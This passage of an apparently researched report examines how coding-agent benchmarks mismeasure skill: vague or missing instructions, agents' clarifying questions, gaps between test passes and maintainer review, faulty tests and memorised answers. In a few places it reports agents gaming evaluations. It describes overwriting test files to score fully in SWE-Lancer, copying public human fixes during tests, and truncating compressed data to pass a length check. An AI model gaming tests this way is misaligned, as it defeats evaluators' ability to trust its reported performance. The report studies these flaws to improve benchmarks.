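The 25% success rate with ambiguous goals measures how often agents correctly guess what the benchmark's designers had in mind. In one task, the complete instructions ask for the number of lines in a file, and the ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of it. The answer key still expects the number of lines, so a person who wrote a helpful paragraph would fail. The agents' results were also erratic, as guesses would be. With an ambiguous goal, a given model and harness succeeded on a task at least once in three attempts 39.7% of the time, but on all three attempts only 10.8% of the time. With complete instructions, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%.

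### A different order of merit

Incomplete instructions also changed how the systems ranked. With complete instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates, at about 84% and 82%, with DeepSeek V4 Flash just behind. Across the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Flash led with 24.8%, while Sol fell to fourth place with 17.0% and Luna to last with 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model with complete instructions, did best when the goal was missing.

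The rankings of the harnesses also changed, and each harness's effect depended on the model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on incomplete versions by 8.6 points but lowered Sol's by 8.1.

The GPT models do not seem to have fallen because they asked more questions, which the scoring treats as failures. Both DeepSeek models asked more often than either GPT model, and the order of the models stayed the same when Huang and colleagues estimated the results if every question had been answered. A company that chooses an agent by its score on complete instructions could therefore easily choose the wrong one for vague work.

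That estimate replaces the result of every run in which the agent asked for information with the same system's average result on the complete version. The gain in success is the share of runs that asked, multiplied by the average improvement in those runs:

- Goal missing: 0.318 × 75.5 points ≈ 24 points, which raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%.
- Constraints missing: 0.049 × 64.8 points ≈ 3 points, which raises success from 0% to 3.2%.

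These are estimates of what the agents' questions could have achieved, and they are probably too high because they assume that the reply restores all the missing information and don't count any rule the agent broke before it asked. They still show why asking helps so little with constraints. An answer would have helped nearly as much, but agents asked in fewer than one run in twenty.

Agents often failed to ask even when the goal was missing. In one set of 141 such runs by GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 ended with the task incomplete and no rule broken. The agent asked for information in 55 of those 112 runs and asked nothing in the other 57.

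### Which deletions matter

A designer can't easily tell from a task's text whether an agent needs a particular fact, so *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested each deletion by running agents on the shortened task. The method, developed at Scale AI, starts from any well-specified task and has three stages.

First, a language model picks out pieces of information that could be removed and sorts them into four types. *Goal* is what to produce, *constraint* is the rules and thresholds to apply, *input* is where the data or tools are, and *context* is background such as jargon and business rules. (A constraint here is often an ordinary parameter like "the top five", whereas in AM-Bench it is a limit on what the agent may do.) The model also gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how badly the task would go with a wrong value and one for how easily an agent could work the value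 out. These give a priority for removal:

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

The name of an output file, which nobody could guess, might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder would score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

In the second stage, the model rewrites the task, deleting one or two of these pieces or replacing them with vague or generic words. One original task is to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with an exact colour code, and to centre every value horizontally. In the vague version, the colour becomes "a specific shade of blue", and in the generic version it becomes "an appropriate color". The version with deletions includes only an instruction to change the colour, without naming one, and the centring instruction becomes "Make sure all cell values are in their cells".

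Finally, agents attempt each variant several times, and their results determine its class:

- *Outcome-critical*: every attempt fails.
- *Divergent*: some attempts succeed, and the attempts end in different states.
- *Benign*: every attempt succeeds, so the agents evidently worked out the missing fact.

Pu and colleagues discard variants in which the deletion creates a different but valid task. For example, removing the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves "find all users", which an agent can do perfectly and still be marked wrong. Such a filter would have improved AM-Bench's line-counting task.

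The published set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which covers code repairs. In one condition, agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had access to the deleted facts. The table shows the share of tasks on which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts, averaged over four or five models from late 2025.

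| Source of the tasks | Complete instructions | Incomplete | Incomplete, with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Pu and colleagues chose the mix of classes, so the drops don't measure how much typical vagueness lowers scores. Half of the MCP-Atlas variants are outcome-critical, meaning that agents had already failed them in the trials. The recovery with a helpful user is more informative than the drops. On the outcome-critical variants, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 14% without a user and recovered to 70% with one. The answers were available throughout, so the agent lost the remaining 30 points by not asking, asking badly, or misusing the answers.

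The two studies seem to disagree about whether vague or missing information does more harm. In Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, in all three areas. But in a test of LHAW's rewriting methods, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19.2% of the variants with vague wording and 29.6% of those with deleted information. The results probably differ because AM-Bench's ambiguous versions tend to keep more of the information, so the agent can choose the right option from several. LHAW's vague wording removes the fact as completely as deletion does, and a phrase like "the file" makes the gap harder to notice.

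### Asking or assuming

Models differ greatly in how often they ask questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 questioned the simulated user in 81% of runs and gained 22 points to reach 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, though it started higher, at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking often doesn't always help as much. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and gained only 6.5 points.

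A sentence in the prompt can change how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, and in another that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 runs per condition, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The answers raised its average partial credit by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive.

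An earlier experiment, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tested separately whether agents ask questions and how well they use the answers. GPT-4o shortened the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified into summaries without the important details. When the prompt required agents to question a simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full information, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

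When asking was optional, many models went ahead without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 was told to ask if anything was unclear, but it asked no questions about 44% of the shortened issues. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions about any of them, even when the prompt said that success depended on asking. It solves ordinary SWE-bench tasks about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, so skill at fixing code evidently doesn't guarantee skill at noticing missing information.

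Wrong assumptions do more damage when the agent works on live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers 69 task families in DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. Each family keeps the environment and the safe action fixed and varies how clear the intention is, how clearly the request identifies its target, and how widely a mistake could spread. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the request left the target ambiguous. Cues about how far the damage could spread had little effect, whereas a careful engineer would check twice before deleting something many customers depend on.

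### What to ask, and whether agents can learn it

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing facts matter most in software repairs. They began with 112 real SWE-bench issues that expert reviewers had marked as badly underspecified, and sorted the reviewers' complaints into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce, software versions and external references. GPT-5 then rewrote complete issues with some of these categories removed. The success rate of an agent built on the open model Seed OSS 36B fell from 43.8% to 23.7% on 700 of the rewritten issues.

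To compare the categories, they trained a model to predict success from the categories of information present. They then computed each category's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that category is added to each possible combination of the others. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the highest value at 0.183. Implementation details came next at 0.098, and expected behaviour had a value of 0.057.

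The order makes sense, because an error message often names the file and line where the program failed. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the order is only suggestive. The paper also argues that the information people leave out most often isn't the information that matters most. That claim is shakier, because the paper's table lists error information as the most common gap, at 65% of issues, while its text gives that figure for expected behaviour. If the table is right, error information is both the most common gap and the most important one.

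The same study shows that asking can be trained. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig took Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and rewarded it for questions that met four conditions:

1. The issue does not already contain the answer.
2. The question is specific to this issue and doesn't repeat another question.
3. The user could plausibly answer it. Most users can paste an error message, but few know the internal state of a cache.
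4. It concerns a category with a high Shapley value.

If a set of questions failed one condition, it earned no credit for the later ones, so the model couldn't score well by asking for facts it already had. The trained model, CLARITI, then wrote questions for the Seed OSS agent on 250 incomplete issues, and a simulated user answered them from the full text.

| Who wrote the questions | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
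|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5, so the two performed about equally, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information (14.4 of 19.2 percentage points). A version trained without the reward for answerable questions asked 2.5 questions per issue and solved only 24.4% of the issues, barely better than asking nothing.

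Other work also suggests that training can improve this skill. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a dataset called IN3. Across vague and complete instructions together, it judged correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. If developers widely adopt such methods, results from agents without this training will soon overstate the problem, at least when the user knows the missing fact and the agent can tell that it is missing.

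### Requirements that nobody writes down

Some requirements are so obvious to people that no task author would think to write them down, so an experiment can't delete them from the instructions. In the blog post *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Jonathan P. Gabor describes asking GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, the program developers use to record successive versions of a project. The code passed simple tests, but on closer inspection it had four problems. Two broke the written instructions, and one was a defensible design choice. The fourth was a security hole that let users commit and modify files outside the project's folder, which could allow a malicious project to overwrite other files on a computer.

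The instructions did not mention the security hole, so a hidden test for it would penalise the agent for breaking a rule it never received, a common fault in benchmarks. Adding the rule to the instructions would make the test fair, but the task would no longer show whether the agent thinks of such things by itself. A designer who adds a rule for every edge case ends up measuring little more than the ability to follow a detailed list. Gabor would rather leave obvious requirements out and see which ones agents miss.

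Gabor also ran the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex a few times, and it still left the hole open in 75% of runs. A reader of the post objected that a reasonable developer might leave this protection for later in a minimal first version, especially without knowing what the program was for, and that agents might do better if told the code was for a real product. The objection is fair, and a human baseline could answer it. If most developers closed the hole without prompting, it would be reasonable to test agents on it even though the instructions don't mention it. Gabor's post has no human baseline, so it illustrates the designer's problem but doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

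### Whether deleted text resembles real vagueness

The main objection to all these experiments is that deleting information from instructions doesn't reproduce the way real requests are vague. In real work, the missing fact is often in the code or the project's history, or known to a colleague, and sometimes nobody knows the goal yet.

The wording of the altered tasks is odd in places, as the spreadsheet example shows. *Ambig-SWE* compared its shortened issues with real issues that reviewers had judged underspecified. Unsurprisingly, the real ones contained more error messages, code snippets and links, since GPT-4o had been prompted to make the summaries too abstract to solve. But some real issues are just as bare, including one that contains little more than a statement that a mathematics package needs text printing for a certain function. The paper didn't test agents on the real underspecified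 issues, because no verified complete versions exist to compare them with.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig probably have the most realistic rewrites, since they based their categories of missing information on gaps that experts found in real issues and checked a sample for plausibility. In their experiment, missing information roughly halved the success rate. That is a better guide to how much a vague bug report lowers an agent's success rate than the collapse in AM-Bench, though it comes from one fairly weak agent, and GPT-5 removed categories at random instead of in their natural proportions.

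It is largely true that agents can find missing facts elsewhere when those facts are in the code. Incomplete instructions lowered agents' scores by 18 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where they have a large codebase to search, and by 52 points on MCP-Atlas. This comparison is rough because the mix of variants also differs. *Ambig-SWE* provides more direct evidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of issues when it had asked the user which files to change and 38% when it hadn't. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%, which suggests that it could usually find the files by itself. Both models tended to explore the code first and then ask only for information they couldn't find there.

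When people hold the missing facts, the experiments are harder than real work in one way and easier in another. The agent has fewer places to look than it would in a workplace, with no old emails, chat messages or memories of last year's bugs. But the simulated user is always available and reliably knows the missing facts, while a real manager may be on holiday or remember the details wrongly. It isn't clear which difference has the larger effect. *SWE-Clar* (2026) is somewhat closer to contract work, because an agent may question a simulated client for as long as it likes and must decide for itself when it knows enough to start building, although the client's requirements are still written down before the agent asks anything.

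None of the experiments covers the case where nobody knows the goal yet. Each starts from a complete task, so a right answer exists and the agent only has to recover it. A lab head who complains that experiments take too long may not know whether a smaller model would be good enough, so the agent couldn't find out by asking. It would have to try something, show the result and help revise the goal, and none of these benchmarks gives credit for that. The results therefore apply much better to an engineer with a badly written ticket than to a researcher starting a project.

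## Checks of automatic scores against expert review

In most of the studies so far, an agent succeeded if its work passed a fixed set of tests. Such tests can accept work that an expert would reject, which makes agents look better than they are, or reject valid work, which makes them look worse. An expert has to read the work to measure either error.

### Passing code that was not ready to use

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

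The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness. It worked on a copy of the project from before the human fix and never saw the human author's tests. METR's researchers read all the issues and judged that an agent could solve them without private knowledge, since both projects' developers discuss their work in public. Vague or incomplete requests therefore probably do not explain the failures, and the study mostly concerns the difficulty of checking results.

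The agent passed the human author's tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). The researchers took one random run for each of 15 issues and asked whether a maintainer could merge it (accept it into the project) without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was fit to merge. The table shows the share of runs with each kind of fault.

| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
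|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as long-winded or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the core function were about as common in passing runs as in failing ones. This is weak evidence because only four runs passed, but it suggests that the tests measured one part of the job and gave little information about the rest.

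In one passing run, for example, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text and counts an emoji as one character even when the computer stores it as several. Its code passed all 26 tests, and the researchers found it functionally identical to the human version. But it was longer, did not use a counting function already in the library, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

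The average estimate was 26 minutes for the four passing runs, a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the work from scratch, and 42 minutes for all 15 runs. So a passing solution could still save a maintainer a good deal of work, though the estimates are very rough and don't come from the maintainers.

Some of the faults also reflect the test setup. The prompt told the agent to run the project's formatting checks but did not mention documentation, so the agent had to notice the project's conventions on its own, as a new contributor would. Both projects are old and have strict standards, and METR expects agents to do better where standards are lower.

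### What maintainers would merge

In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. For each patch, they decided whether to merge it or request changes, and gave their reasons. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

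The researchers mixed in 47 of the original human patches. They told the maintainers that some patches came from people, but not which ones. This blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a fix that is already in the project or recognise an AI's style.

The human patches also served as a check on the maintainers' consistency. The projects had already accepted all of them, but the maintainers in the study accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues and the maintainers would merge 24 of its patches, the corrected merge rate is 24 / 0.68, or about 35%. This reduces the gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate from 36 percentage points to about 25.

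The real results were close to this invented case. On average, the corrected merge rate was 24 points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points below without the correction. Even after the correction, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected human ones. If they recognised some of the human fixes and accepted them for that reason, 68% is too high and the correction is too small. On the other hand, they had no automatic checks and were reviewing old issues by present-day habits. METR also tried a looser standard, which counted any test-passing patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the agents' scores were still about half their test scores, so disagreement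 over finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. On many issues where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Anthropic models of its time.

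It isn't clear whether the gap was growing or staying the same. The merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

The level is much better established than the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon on these issues of about 50 minutes when measured by the tests and about 8 minutes when measured by the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are imprecise because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

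### One attempt and no feedback

Human contributors seldom get a patch accepted on the first try. They revise it in response to the maintainer's comments until both are satisfied. The human patches in the study had been through this process, while the agents had one attempt and received no comments. METR raises this objection itself and does not claim that agents are unable to pass a maintainer's review. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

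For code quality, the objection seems right. A comment such as "use the counting function we already have" is easy to follow. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) also provides a little direct evidence. In its method, one language model explores the project and writes a list of requirements for a task, and another grades a patch against the list without running it. In early trials, the agent that wrote the patch received the list of requirements it had not met. It then solved more issues in some projects, but no more in others.

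Each round of comments takes up a maintainer's time, and neither of METR's studies measured how many rounds an agent would need to produce an acceptable patch. An agent that needs one short comment is useful, but one that needs six rounds may take up more time than it saves, even if the final patch is just as good.

Some faults appear only after a pull request is merged, so merging is an imperfect standard too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and compared them with merged human ones in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 20% of human merges needed a fix, for example, about 29% of agent merges would. The agent that wrote the pull request also supplied 69.6% of the fixes. At the time of merging, little distinguished the pull requests that would need repair from the rest, so maintainers probably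 miss some of the same faults that tests miss.

### Newer models and other kinds of task

The models in METR's two studies are more than a year old. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used language models to audit runs that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks.

The auditing model lists the requirements in a task's instructions, looks for one that the agent's code seems to break, and writes a new test for it. The test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the agent's. A second model then reads the instructions and rejects the test if the instructions don't require the behaviour it checks. Of 8,862 runs, 4,487 had passed the original tests, and this procedure found a broken requirement in 1,545 of those, or 34.4%. Counting these runs as failures lowered the success rate from 50.6%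 to 33.2%.

In one case, the original test checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. The agent had shortened the file by cutting off the end of the compressed data, which made it impossible to unpack.

These are breaches of the instructions rather than matters of taste, so strict maintainers can't fully explain the first kind of error. But 34.4% doesn't estimate the share a reviewer would reject, because one fault in an unusual case is enough to count. The method also examines only passing runs, so it can only lower a score. It has no human baseline like METR's 68%, because the reference solution can't fail (any test it fails is thrown out) and nobody ran the same search on other competent programmers' solutions.

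Automatic checks and fuller review also give different results on work other than bug fixes. *SWE Atlas* (2026) covers two other programming jobs. In one, the agent writes tests for existing code, and the automatic check plants faults in that code to see whether the tests catch them. In the other, the agent reorganises code without changing what it does, and the check reruns the project's own tests. In both, models passed the automatic check more often than they passed a rubric that also covered matters such as the code's maintainability and whether the agent had cleaned up after itself.

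### Errors in both directions

Automatic scoring also goes wrong for simpler reasons. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 widely used benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for designers. Much of it concerns two conditions. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can do a task when, and only when, it has the skill the task is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* if a passing score means that the agent did the task. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

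They found that such flaws can make an estimate wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. For example, in 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the right response leaves the booking as it was. The scoring code checks only the booking, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, all of which is error. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

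In SWE-Lancer, the set of freelance jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test data but never the shape of the data, and so overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, scored a leading open agent 28 points too low on its browser tasks, because websites had changed since the benchmark's release and broken 13 of the 46 tasks.

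The 100% figure is a worst case, which Zhu and colleagues demonstrated with agents that cheated or did nothing. Published scores from honest runs will usually be much more accurate. The checklist is also better for finding broken scoring code than for finding overly narrow definitions of success. A benchmark could satisfy every item about testing and still give full marks to the emoji function that METR's reviewers sent back.

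### Requirements that only the test contains

The second error, rejecting valid work, often happens because benchmark designers reuse tests written for the original fix. Suppose customers report that the export crashes for an account with no orders. An engineer could stop the crash by producing a file with only the column headings, an empty file, or a message that there is nothing to export. If the original engineer chose the headings and added a test that compares the exported file with a line of headings, that test would reject the other two fixes.

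A benchmark author later uses the customers' report as the instructions and the engineer's test as the scoring code. An agent that writes an empty file fails, although it did everything the customers asked for in their report. The engineer wrote the test to keep later changes from undoing one decision, not to separate good solutions from bad ones.

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified require behavior that the issue doesn't specify. One issue describes a crash in Django, a framework for building websites, when someone enters an out-of-range year. Gerek and colleagues examined patches from 15 systems. Thirteen patches extended the existing error handling, which already returned a fallback text for other malformed dates. The human fix returned the text "0-0-0" instead. The tests check for exactly that text, which the issue never mentions, and none of the 15 patches passed.

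OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too *narrow* and enforced a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the human author happened to choose and that does not appear in the issue. A correct solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too *wide* and checked for things outside the description. In one example, the human author had fixed three problems in a mathematical function at once, and the tests cover all three although the task description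 includes only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, on which a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, about a sixth of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. All 82 had passed the 2024 screening that produced the benchmark, in which three experts reviewed each candidate task.

METR's maintainers seem to have found the opposite of what OpenAI's engineers found. They also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and judged that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. The results differ partly because METR's sample was small and not random. OpenAI's engineers also looked for tests that could reject a valid solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular failed patches were valid. Weaker models seldom produce a patch good enough for an unfair test to change the result.

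Unfair tests account for a larger share of failures when the agent is stronger. Suppose that 10 of every 100 tasks have tests that reject all reasonable solutions except the author's own. An agent that finds a reasonable solution to 40% of tasks will lose about 4 points to unfair tests and 60 to its own mistakes, so only one failure in 16 is unfair. An agent that finds one for 90% of tasks will lose about 9 points to unfair tests and 10 to its own mistakes, so nearly half of its failures are unfair. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports the same pattern in CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. Some of the benchmark's grading errors came to light only once agents were good enough to succeed and be marked wrong.

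The rubric scores of Gerek and colleagues are consistent with this too. For the weakest of their 15 systems, failing patches scored 48 points lower than passing ones on a 100-point scale. For the strongest system, the difference was only 6 points. Its failing patches may have been nearly correct, or the tests may have rejected good work. The rubric scores can't distinguish between these explanations because the judging model never runs the code. It gave one patch 94 points although a misplaced line stopped the program from loading.

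### Repairing the tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and teams of five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. It attributes much of the problem to the fact that the issues, fixes and tests come from long exchanges between people and don't always match outside that context.

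In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. About half of the 480 had defects in the grading software or the test environment. In another 141, the tests required something that the instructions did not state. In one of these 141 tasks, two agents reported an application's name as "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample".

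Their method of checking repairs is good. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a solution from the revised instructions alone. They kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

Most repairs for unstated requirements were short additions, such as an exact value or the wording of a message. As with SWE-bench Verified, the fairer tasks leave an agent less to work out.

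Designers can avoid part of this problem by writing new tests instead of reusing a project's own. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that an independent judge disputed the result in 1.4% of runs on DeepSWE, a benchmark with purpose-written tests, compared with 32.4% on the original SWE-Bench Pro. New tests can still miss faults. The shortened compressed file in the audit by Yao and colleagues had passed DeepSWE's tests.

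### Why accidental vagueness is a poor test

Since real requests are vague, it might seem realistic to leave the vague tasks in. The trouble is what the score on such a task measures. Let *c* be the chance that an agent finds a reasonable solution, and *g* the chance that a reasonable solution of its kind matches the author's unstated choice. Then

$$\text{score} = c \times g$$

In the export example, suppose one agent stops the crash 90% of the time and picks evenly among the three kinds of output. It scores 0.9 × 1/3, or 30%. A weaker agent stops the crash 60% of the time but picks the headings in four cases out of five, so it scores 0.6 × 4/5, or 48%. The weaker agent scores higher because its usual choice happens to match one engineer's.

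People who deal well with a vague request ask a question, choose an option that is easy to reverse, or state their assumptions. A fixed test like AM-Bench's gives no credit for any of this, but it can reward memory. OpenAI found that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to pass underspecified tests, because they already knew the missing detail.

OpenAI distinguishes true underspecification from ordinary ambiguity, which an agent can resolve by studying the nearby code and the project's conventions. If every other export in the product writes column headings for an empty account, an agent ought to do the same, and a test for this is useful and fair even if the task doesn't mention it. Blind re-implementation can distinguish the two cases, as a human baseline could for the security hole in Gabor's Git experiment. The test is fair if four engineers out of five include the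 headings, but if they split about evenly, passing depends on luck.

When a task's materials leave a detail unspecified, the scoring can accept more than one version of it. One of the stdlib-js issues in METR's first study asked for a function that applies an operation to each element of a list. The agent's version returned the list afterwards, while the human version returned nothing. Both the instructions and the tests allowed either behavior.

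Some designers now keep their instructions brief on purpose and try to grade the results fairly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from Cognition, which sells its own coding agent. Its task descriptions are a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and the agent has to infer what the maintainer wants from the code and the project's guidelines. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the conditions under which they would merge a solution. To allow for different valid answers, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording the agent chose, so a good patch wouldn't fail only because `get_annotation` was missing. The task's author also has to write a valid alternative solution and confirm that the grading accepts it.

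A solution that breaks any essential condition scores zero, and the others get a weighted quality score. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks. LLM Reference, a site that tracks leaderboards, lists a higher score of 54.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 in October, on a revised version of the same set. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

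Even careful grading of this kind can depend on one person's choice. In a published example, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer's conditions rule this out because a later change to the function could send the first line to a different place from the rest.

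That is a sensible reason to request a change, but another maintainer might have accepted the patch, since METR's reviewers rejected 32% of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Reviewers at Cognition check every task, and its researchers solve a random sample themselves. But Lu and colleagues don't report how often an experienced contributor would satisfy a maintainer's conditions at the first attempt. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of an agent's low score is due to poor judgement and how much to preferences that a skilled person would also have to guess.

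## Evidence that models have already seen the tasks

Most coding benchmarks take their tasks from public projects, where the bug report, the discussion and the accepted fix have been online for years. AI developers train their models on text and code from the same sites, so a high score may come partly from memory. A model that has already read a maintainer's fix does not have to guess the maintainer's preferences. No single test establishes how much memory raises scores, but the better estimates for SWE-bench Verified range from roughly 4 to 14 percentage points for models from 2025 and early 2026.

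### Four kinds of prior exposure

Suppose the slow-export task came from an open-source project. A model or agent could have an advantage on it in four ways:

| What happened | In the export task | Is it contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was in the training data. | The model read the faster version of `export_orders`. | Yes |
| The project or its discussion was in the training data. | The model read the code, the release notes or the argument about the fix. | Yes, if the material gives away the task or its answer |
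| The developer trained the model on similar tasks. | The model practised on thousands of slow functions from other projects. | No |
| The agent found the answer during the test. | The agent looked up a later version of the project and copied the fix. | No |

General familiarity with a project is a borderline case. A model trained on all the code of Django, the web framework, can navigate it the way an experienced Django developer can. That advantage carries over to other work on Django but not to a company's private code.

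Practice on similar tasks gives an agent a real skill, so its score on those tasks is accurate. But a reader would be wrong to assume that the agent is equally good at other work of the same length. Searching for memorised answers would not reveal whether the skill carries over.

An agent can look up the answer during a test if the evaluators' setup allows it, even if its training data contained none of the tasks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that agents on SWE-bench Verified read the project's later history, found the human-written fix and copied it. Searching for an existing fix is good practice at work, but a new bug usually has none. Using recent tasks doesn't prevent copying, because the fix is normally public before anyone runs the test. In *SWE-rebench*, a talk about a benchmark of recent tasks, Badertdinov (2026) says that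 evaluators must also block access to existing solutions.

### Reciting the fix

The most direct way to check for contamination is to ask a model for the answer without showing it the code. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the benchmark had faulty tests and partly because models could give answers without seeing the code.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the task's name, description, tests and accepted fix, and 15 turns to draw out details by varying its questions. Another model judged how much information each reply added beyond what the questions had supplied. All three models reproduced the exact fix or specific wording for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the bug report and the corrected rule for valid usernames from only the identifier `django__django-11099`. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted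 a programmer's comment word for word and named the file and function it came from.

OpenAI had another model check whether GPT-5 had leaked the answers in its questions, then reviewed the strongest cases by hand. Those cases show that memorisation occurs, but OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks they represent.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers split each bug report into pieces, revealed them to a model from the vaguest to the most specific, and checked whether the model gave correct details it had not yet received. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled the changed code or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure is less reliable because it includes correct names of files and functions, which a model can sometimes guess.

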